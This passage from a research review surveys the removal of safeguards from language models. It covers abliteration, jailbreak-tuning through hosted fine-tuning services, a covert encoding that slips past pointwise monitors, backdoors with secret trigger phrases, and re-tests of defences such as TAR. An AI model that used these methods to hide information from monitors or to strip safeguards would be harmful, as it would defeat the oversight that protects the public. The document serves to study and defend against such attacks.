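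Halloran then fine-tuned the abliterated models on 243,000 ordinary instructions. This restored some of the refusals in every model and generally made the models worse at writing jailbreaks. The result is odd, given that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals in many other cases. It also isn't much of a defence, because someone who removed a model's safeguards on purpose has no reason to restore them.

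### Mathematics after abliteration

Abliteration can also seriously damage a model, depending on the tool. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested four abliteration tools on sixteen models with roughly 7 to 15 billion weights. Only one tool worked on all sixteen, and only three models have complete benchmark scores from before and after abliteration. Those scores cover three of the tools, one of which searches automatically through many possible edits while the other two make a single pass. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

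| Model | Original | Searching tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |

The searching tool lowered Yi's score by nearly nineteen points, far more than the test's standard error of about 1.3 points. The gain of 1.5 points from tool A could easily be due to chance. On MMLU and a commonsense test, no tool lowered the average score by as much as one point.

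Mathematics is probably more fragile because a solution has many steps and one mistake can ruin it. If a model gets each of eight steps right 98% of the time, it solves about 85% of the problems (0.98⁸). If an edit lowers the rate per step to 95%, it solves only about 66%. Errors can't build up this way in a multiple-choice question that needs one recalled fact.

Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle refusal and mathematics may overlap. Both single-pass tools left Yi's mathematics intact, though, so the loss wasn't inevitable. But the 2025 study reports refusal rates only for the searching tool, so the single-pass tools may have preserved ability partly by removing fewer refusals.

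The check on harmless requests, which usually compares the probabilities of the first token before and after the edit, didn't predict the damage either. DeepSeek's first-token probabilities shifted the least of the eight models measured, yet it lost 4.5 points in mathematics. Mistral's shifted about seven times as much, and it lost almost nothing. In the 2026 study, Young also found that a small shift in the first token didn't guarantee a small loss of ability. An edit can leave the start of an answer unchanged and still disrupt a later calculation.

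### Side effects when there is nothing to refuse

Exam scores may also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* with a task that never triggers refusals. Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each played the research director of an investment fund. They read the same analyst briefs and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the next week. The four models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 shares over 18 weeks with five attempts at each decision.

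The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Weekly share prices are also nearly unpredictable, so a steady difference between two models more likely reflects their tendencies than their skill.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "up" predictions | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Change in average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
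| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Decisions that chose a one-week horizon | Almost 100% in both | About 95% to 55% |

Both abliterated models became more optimistic, in falling markets as well as rising ones. One became more confident and the other less, so reduced inhibition alone doesn't explain the results. None of the models showed any skill at predicting prices. The abliterated Gemma seemed to earn more, but it did better only in rising weeks and did worse in falling ones.

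The models could still follow instructions. All four always produced output in the required format, and Qwen scored the same on every such check before and after its safeguards were removed. The abliterated Gemma was slightly less specific about what would change its conclusion, giving a concrete price or level in 85% of answers, down from 95%.

Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before running the experiment. Another registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed, and the findings on wording are exploratory. The study covers only one task, in Polish, and one supplier's abliterated models. The supplier's exact procedure isn't fully public, so the edit may have involved more than removing one direction.

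Some apparent side effects came from the software around the models. The abliterated Gemma had an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded those results and reran the model with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed in different ways, and its main finding, that abliteration removed low-confidence answers, did not replicate in the cleaner test.

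### Finding and repairing security flaws

In some legitimate work, a stripped model can look more capable because it answers more often. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on defensive security tasks. The models had to detect flaws in code, classify them and find the lines responsible. Each version of Gemma also had to write patches for 59 known flaws in Java programs, with each request worded three ways, for 177 attempts.

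| Stage reached | Original Gemma | Abliterated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch applies to the program | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Patched program compiles | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Patch blocks the known attack | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Patch passes all tests | 1.1% (2 patches) | 3.4% (6 patches) |

Most of the gap between the two models came from the wording of the request. The original model produced a usable patch for 32 of the 59 flaws when the request used ordinary code-review language, 13 when it said the review was authorised, and 8 when it used security terminology. The abliterated model produced 40 usable patches with the ordinary wording and a total of 80 with the other two.

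With the ordinary wording, two of the original model's Java patches passed every test, compared with one of the abliterated model's. The original also led by 7 to 4 on 65 flaws in C and C++, and by 6 to 5 on 71 in Python. These counts are too small to rank the two versions, but they suggest that abliteration mainly made Gemma more willing to write patches when the request mentioned security, without making it better at repairing code.

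Abliteration helped a little with finding the faulty lines. Gemma's top guess was right 10.1% of the time, up from 9.0%, and Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time, up from 4.1%. The original and abliterated versions both gave usable answers almost every time on this task, so fewer refusals can't explain the gain. On detecting flaws, abliteration changed the scores by about one percentage point, up for one model and down for the other.

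### FAR.AI's safety gap

Li and colleagues measure usefulness by multiplying the share of usable answers by their quality. The research organisation FAR.AI had earlier applied a similar calculation to dangerous knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on dangerous knowledge × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

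The safety gap is how much the product of a model's accuracy and compliance rises when someone strips its safeguards. The researchers measure accuracy in biology with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. They count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal doesn't hide what the model can answer. They measure compliance with a separate set of open-ended harmful requests and score the responses with the StrongREJECT judge.

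Here is an example with invented numbers, in which stripping raises compliance from 10% to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.60 |

If stripping makes a small and a large model equally willing to answer harmful requests, the large one has more knowledge to share. When stripping leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap between a model's harmful capability before and after is its accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap widened with size in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, which they stripped by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests and answers. Larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly, and stripping made them much more compliant. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*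 reports a widening gap in the Qwen 2.5 family as well.

The measure is only a rough guide to danger. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random has an accuracy of 0.25 and would score 0.225 at 90% compliance. Multiplying average accuracy by average compliance also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on the exam, and the jailbreak results show that this can be badly wrong. A direct test would need realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts. The researchers know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could be a security risk.

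### Why reports of damage disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the editing tools. One tool lowered Yi's mathematics score by nearly nineteen points, while two others barely changed it. The effect also depends on the model, since the tool that damaged Yi barely affected Mistral.

The measured loss for a single model can also depend on the benchmark. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports an abliterated model whose score on a combat-medicine test hardly changed, while its score on another military test fell by 16.2%. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), an abliterated Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 on twenty harmless chemistry tasks and the original scored 0.87, a difference not much larger than the margins of error. Studies that rely on MMLU will tend to report small losses,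 because abliteration seems to harm factual recall less than long calculations.

The method used to judge answers also affects how many refusals an edit appears to remove. Young (2025) counted 72.2% of 900 answers from abliterated models as non-refusals by searching for refusal phrases, and 95.7% by using a trained classifier. Many answers included a warning and then attempted the task. A phrase search would make the edits look less effective than they were, and any loss of ability look larger relative to the refusals removed.

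How much these losses matter depends on who is using the model. A company that uses a single abliterated model is stuck with its faults, including ones that standard benchmarks miss. An attacker can remove a model's safeguards in several ways, test each version and keep the best, so the smallest reported losses are the better guide to the risk. Those losses are close to zero for several chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Hardly any of these before-and-after comparisons cover models with more than 31 billion weights, and none measures how much a stripped model would help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI tried to estimate that for gpt-oss before releasing it.

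## Fine-tuning services for hosted models

Most of the capability tests above used open-weight models. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model runs the training on its own servers, so it has several chances to stop an attack.

OpenAI launched its self-service fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and thousands of organisations then trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. Customers choose a base model and supply the training examples, but control little else. When Qi and colleagues used the service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data.

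The provider can step in at five points:

| Stage | What the provider can do | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Choose who may fine-tune, and which models | Attackers who look like ordinary customers |
| Uploaded data | Screen the examples and reject the file | Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals |
| Training | Fix the settings, limit how far the model moves, add refusal examples | Attacks strong enough to outweigh the added examples |
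| Finished model | Test it on harmful requests and block it if it fails | Behaviour that appears only under conditions the test leaves out |
| Use | Filter requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts | Harmful exchanges that look innocent one at a time |

Because a provider controls the training, it can enforce some defences that an open-weight developer can't, such as the strict limits on the first five tokens described earlier. It can also add refusal examples to every customer's file. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusal examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusal examples.

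### Screening the uploaded data

OpenAI was already screening uploaded data when Qi and colleagues ran their experiments. To test how well such screening could work, they gave their 100 plainly harmful training examples to three moderation tools, including Perspective and Detoxify, which detect toxic language.

| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 17% | 21% |
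| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

These tools probably did badly because they look for abusive or explicit language, and a request for help with a crime can be polite. When GPT-4 judged the 100 examples against the usage policies, it gave all of them the highest harm score, but the live fine-tuning service flagged none. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set its screening to be less likely to reject data than the public moderation tool.

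The GPT-4 result shows that a provider could have caught this attack in 2023 with a model it already had. But screening requires the provider to inspect its customers' data, which may be confidential or commercially valuable. It can also miss attacks that don't use openly harmful examples. Ten examples with no harmful content, which neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools flagged, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

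### FAR.AI's tests of three companies' models

Providers had more than a year to improve their checks before FAR.AI tested them again. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) covers the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. It also covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

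The researchers used jailbreak-tuning on all four models. Google's service didn't block harmful training data, so they uploaded only harmful examples there. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had screening, which the researchers got past by mixing a few harmful examples into many harmless ones.

Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest StrongREJECT score was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and rarely refused.

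One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but when the researchers read its output, they found it had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. They instead reported a version whose answers they had checked and found typically detailed. Nobody tested whether the instructions in any of the answers would work.

FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July. It added newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and reported scores close to the maximum on nearly all of them. A training job on a hosted model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general ability scored about the same on MMLU as before fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower.

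Their results also suggest how much screening helped. When the researchers mixed plain harmful examples, without a jailbreak, into mostly harmless data, GPT-4o's score rose only to about 0.35. No screening forced them to dilute the data on Gemini, so they could also test a file containing only harmful examples. Compared with a file containing a small share of harmful examples, it made Gemini 1.5 Flash more harmful by around 50 percentage points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20. Screening that forces an attacker to dilute the data therefore weakens the attack, though the effect was smaller on the newer model, which was easier to jailbreak-tune.

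Murphy and colleagues wrote in February that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks, and that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend these models. Attackers would need more skill to get past the filter, but the researchers know of no way to guarantee that a fine-tunable model is safe against more sophisticated attacks.

### The limit of checking one item at a time

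Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that filters of the usual kind can't be enough, however accurate they become. These filters, which they call pointwise defences, judge a single training example or a single exchange without looking at any others.

Suppose a pointwise filter gives each item x a score s(x) and blocks it if the score is above a threshold t. An item that an honest customer might also send gets the same score whoever sends it, so the filter can't block it for an attacker without blocking it for honest customers too. An attacker who can build the whole attack from such items will therefore get past any pointwise filter that honest customers can tolerate.

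Whether an attacker can do that depends on two assumptions. One is that providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the task is harmless. For example, a website moderator might ask a model to classify a threatening message. OpenAI's published rules for its models allowed requests to translate, summarise or classify harmful text. A harmful question can therefore reach the model inside a permitted request.

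The other assumption is that a model has several equally ordinary ways to answer a request, and that the same ways recur across many requests. The choice among them can carry information. If there are four, one answer carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to pick an option in a four-option question. Fine-tuning can teach the model a code that gives each choice a hidden meaning, while each answer remains one that the original model could easily have given.

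Davies and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. They used OpenAI's live service, which accepted their training data. They also built two monitors from another OpenAI model, one to look for breaches of OpenAI's rules and one to look for anything suspicious. The table shows how many of the 61 explosives questions in the final test the fine-tuned model answered correctly without being blocked. The two older attacks, from 2024, hide harmful text in a cipher or in verse.

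| Attack | No monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise-undetectable, version 1 | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Pointwise-undetectable, version 2 | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Older attack, cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% |
| Older attack, verse | 90.2% | 34.4% |

The monitors worked fairly well against the older attacks, which produce visibly strange text. They had little effect on version 1. Davies and colleagues attribute the drop for version 2 to mistakes by the monitor, which flagged harmful text in the request even though the rules allowed it there.

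A provider that bans harmful text from training files but allows it in ordinary requests is still vulnerable. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model only on harmless general-knowledge questions, and one version answered 96.7% of the explosives questions correctly with both monitors running. It scored 69.2% on copyright theft.

The practical danger is smaller than these percentages suggest. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and language models wrote the answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Davies and colleagues describe how to extend the method to free text by sending one letter per exchange, but they didn't test this and expect that it might reduce the model's ability. A page of 3,000 characters would take 3,000 exchanges, which a provider monitoring an account's overall activity could well notice. The researchers don't think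 their attack is the most practical one, but it shows that pointwise filters can be bypassed, so providers can't rely on them alone.

### Defences that look at more than one item

The argument doesn't apply to a check that compares many items, because the code leaves a pattern across them. Suppose a model's four possible answers are equally likely and unrelated to the hidden question. The chance that ten answers in a row fit a particular code is then (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A check of the whole set could in principle detect such a match if it tested for the right code. Davies and colleagues showed that a model can learn several wordings for each meaning, which makes the pattern harder to find, and training files can be very large.

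The paper lists other defences that its argument doesn't cover. Providers can use training methods that make a model harder to tamper with, add harmless data during fine-tuning, check the model's internal activations for signs of harm, have the fine-tuned model assess requests, or test the finished model on requests of their own. The paper doesn't test any of these defences against its attack.

An attacker can evade tests of the finished model by installing a backdoor, which means training the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built one into GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. On their standard test, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the secret phrase added, the rate rose to 63.3%. A provider that ran only the standard test would probably have approved the model.

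One way around this is to use the training data to work out what to test. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could read examples, question both models, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. If it found a cipher in the training data, for instance, it could encode a harmful question in that cipher and check whether the fine-tuned model answered. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

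The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks, all of which passed ordinary content screening, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of malicious models flagged them at thresholds that allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models.

| Tools available | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
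|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Five tools, including tests adapted to the data | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Combining the evidence more than doubled the detection rate at the stricter threshold. Some of the attacks the agent detected contained no harmful examples for a pointwise filter to find.

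The false-alarm rate is less certain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. With the threshold set to allow no false alarms, the version with five tools caught only 6.2% of the malicious models, while a version with three tools caught 45.3%. Some false alarms occurred because harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and the agent sometimes detected this.

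Even an actual false-positive rate of 1% would create a lot of work for a large service. If a provider ran 100,000 jobs and one in a thousand was malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged job in nineteen would be malicious. A provider could use such an agent to choose jobs for closer review, but rejecting every flagged job would anger many customers.

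### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. The dates below come from OpenAI's current schedule and an earlier version of it, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Customers who haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
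| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with all fine-tuned versions of them |

The service was already limited to models older than OpenAI's main ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, all from April 2025. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, which covers training by rewards, listed only o4-mini. After GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini are removed in October, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will remain. Customers who train a model on the last permitted day will have eight days to use it.

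OpenAI doesn't explain the closure in its schedule. A customer who quoted the company's email on its forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the closure might be meant to save money. Restricting access limits the damage more reliably than any of the filters, because outsiders can't currently use this route to strip safeguards from OpenAI's newest models.

For customers who can still train, the guide describes a test of every finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. If a model falls below the pass mark in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. A training file needs only ten examples, the same number that stripped GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023, so the company relies on these checks, not the minimum file size, to catch unsafe models.

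These tests can also go wrong for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on the forum, a customer reported that GPT-4.1 mini failed the tests after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same settings and random seed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this. Some inconsistency is likely in any case, given the differences Fraser and colleagues found between repeated training runs.

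Other companies' published positions are older:

| Service | Models | Checks | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models, including GPT-4o | Screens the training data and tests the finished model | March 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Screens the training data | July 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models | Doesn't screen the training data | July 2025 |

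According to Microsoft's documentation, a training job fails if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and the customer pays nothing. The other two rows come from Murphy and colleagues' July paper, which also reports that Google's separate Gemini API behaved quite differently from Vertex AI. All three companies may have changed their models and checks since then.

### Logs, bans and withdrawal

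In 2023, Qi and colleagues argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of hosted models closer to those of open-weight ones. The FAR.AI results support this for compliance with harmful requests, which was about as high in a stripped GPT-4o as in a stripped open-weight model. But a hosted model stays on the provider's servers after the attack, so the provider can still intervene.

The provider can filter the model's answers, which FAR.AI thought would have been enough against its own attacks. It can also keep records and search them for patterns that don't show up in a single exchange. One of OpenAI's interfaces stores responses for 30 days by default, according to the OpenAI guide. If the provider finds misuse, it can close the account and delete the model. All of these measures depend on noticing the misuse, and a ban doesn't retrieve answers an attacker has already saved or stop them from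 opening another account.

The provider can also withdraw the base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to retire one sooner over safety or compliance concerns. It retires fine-tuned versions at the same time as their base model, so any stripped version of GPT-3.5 Turbo still on its servers will stop working by 23 October 2026. A stripped copy of Llama 2 can be run for as long as someone keeps the file.

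## Training models to resist tampering, and the re-tests

A developer that releases a model's weights, unlike a provider that hosts the model, has to build all of its protection into the model before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, usually by training the model so that later harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. The papers introducing these defences mostly report good results, but outside testers have mostly found the defences weak.

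### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is one of the most heavily tested defences. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeatedly attacked their own model during training, each time adjusting the weights the attack had started from to make it less effective.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on text about dangerous subjects. A little fine-tuning can undo a safeguard like this, so they then trained the model for 750 rounds. In each round, an inner loop took the current weights and fine-tuned them for 64 steps, as an attacker would. An outer loop then measured how well the safeguard had survived and adjusted the original weights to help it survive better. In symbols, the training solves

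minimise over θ: λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous ability. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, predicts ordinary text well and keeps its activations on that text close to their original values. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

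Calculating exactly how a change to θ would alter the result of 64 further training steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR uses an approximation. Suppose a model has one weight, with a value of 1, and the simulated attack moves it to 3. TAR computes a small change that would reduce the loss at 3, say −0.1, and applies it to the starting weight, which becomes 0.9. This treats the attack as a fixed shift of 2, although an attack from a slightly different starting point would take a slightly different path.

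The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. The researchers got better results by training the attacked model to be uncertain about dangerous text than by making the attacker's loss as high as possible. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, and four probabilities of 0.25 give the maximum, about 1.39. When the researchers maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, which then quickly recovered. Training for high entropy eventually held the attack back at every step of the inner loop.

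The main tests used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that also disrupts activations but doesn't simulate attacks.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | Score on other subjects, original and TAR |
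|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Fine-tuning attacks almost completely reversed RMU, while models trained with TAR still scored fairly close to random guessing. TAR lowered scores on unrelated exam subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The post-attack scores are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, but a real attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its training.

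TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

Other researchers let harmful fine-tuning proceed but arrange for it to destroy the model's general ability. One such method is SEAM, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compared with TAR. SEAM's self-destructive loss is

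L_SD = cos(g_harm, g_useful)

where g_harm is the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and g_useful is the gradient of its loss on ordinary ones. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Minimising L_SD makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so a step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its ordinary answers worse.

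If a model has two weights, with gradients g_harm = (1, 0) and g_useful = (−0.8, 0.6), both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. An attacker who moves the weights by 0.1 against g_harm lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 but raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.08. If the cosine were +0.8, the same step would lower both losses.

SEAM also trains the model to refuse and to predict harmful answers badly. Unlike TAR, it doesn't simulate an attack. SDD and CTRAP are also self-destructing defences. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that an attacker who reverses this habit also damages the model's ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it produces only an error token in ordinary conversation.

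In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and three, including SEAM, try to make it self-destruct. They argue that all fifteen share the weakness of being designed around a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights only a short distance or trains for only a few steps. SEAM's gradients, for instance, oppose each other at the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed once an attacker's first steps change those weights.

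### The durability study

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and RepNoise, two defences whose developers had made unusually clear claims about them. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions and answers into something close to random noise. Its developers reported that a Llama 2 model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

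The researchers used the released models and kept to the kind of attack that each defence claimed to withstand. In their first test of RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them randomly where the original evaluation had used a fixed order. They ran the attack with five random seeds, and at two of the learning rates the most harmful run was almost as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result. TAR also failed under some seeds when they reran three of its original attacks with TAR's own code.

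They went on to vary other details:

| What they varied | Why it shouldn't matter to a durable defence |
|---|---|
| The order of the training data and the random seed | An attacker can simply run the attack again |
| The software that runs the fine-tuning | Two programs with the same settings should do the same job |
| Small details of the training settings | An attacker will try several |
| The format of the prompts in the final test | The model's knowledge doesn't depend on it |

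In each case, a small change could make a defence much less effective. The re-tests also showed that the original evaluations could miss important side effects of a defence on the model.

*Representation Noising* (2024) partly anticipates these results. It reports that, at the same learning rate, the defence held for three passes over the harmful data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. It gives this sensitivity as the reason for not reporting averages over several seeds.

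Tamirisa and colleagues later narrowed their claims for TAR. The version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 test attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and describes 26 attacks. In it, they thank five of the durability study's researchers for discussions. The revision describes TAR's abilities more accurately and still reports an improvement on earlier methods, but it also means that an attacker willing to run more steps could expect to succeed.

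The same gap appears across the field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested them, the best defences withstood only several hundred. Stephen Casper also worked on the *TamperBench* paper, so the two groups overlap, but the durability study supports the same conclusion.

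### Training for longer

An attacker who can't break a defence in a few hundred fine-tuning steps can run a few hundred more. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences against longer fine-tuning, but not TAR or SEAM. They applied each defence to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. They measured harm and general ability at 21 points in each of the 72 runs.

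In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with its StrongREJECT score rising by 0.372 on average. A defence could slow an attack considerably and still let harmfulness rise a little, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished within 0.013 of the undefended version's score under the same attack.

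The one clear exception was VAA, a defence that gives extra attention to the safety examples on which the model does worst. It kept harmfulness low at every measurement on the model Zephyr-7B-β. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which is roughly what the designers of self-destructing models want. The researchers conclude that current defences can delay or disrupt an attack but mostly don't prevent it.

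### *TamperBench*

Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* to test all the defences in the same way, and presented it at the peer-reviewed conference KDD in August 2026.

The researchers used nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the models on harmful data, including three kinds of jailbreak-tuning and one attack in several languages. Two fine-tuned on harmless data, to imitate accidental damage. The last altered the model's internal representation of the request while the model ran. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or 360 attempts per model. The researchers then took the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score.

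The 21 models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. They included ordinary chat models, base models without safety training, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other teams.

Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, plain harmful fine-tuning 0.82, and harmful LoRA fine-tuning 0.81, so an attacker loses little by choosing the simplest method.

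Small models scored lower because their harmful answers were less specific and less convincing, not because they were safer. After tampering, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and the 8-billion version averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often.

#### What TAR achieved

Among the five defended versions of Llama, only TAR clearly reduced the worst case, by 0.12. But it also greatly lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score, which was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

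Some of that drop came from formatting. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model didn't give the letter the question asked for, and the automatic marking counted those answers as wrong. When another language model marked the answers by content, the score rose to 0.24, but the TAR model was still far behind.

After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The size of the benefit depends on the judge. Hossain and colleagues mainly scored answers with GPT-4o mini, but they repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained for the purpose. It gave TAR an average harmfulness score of 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for undefended Llama. Few developers would give up about half of a model's score on difficult questions for that reduction.

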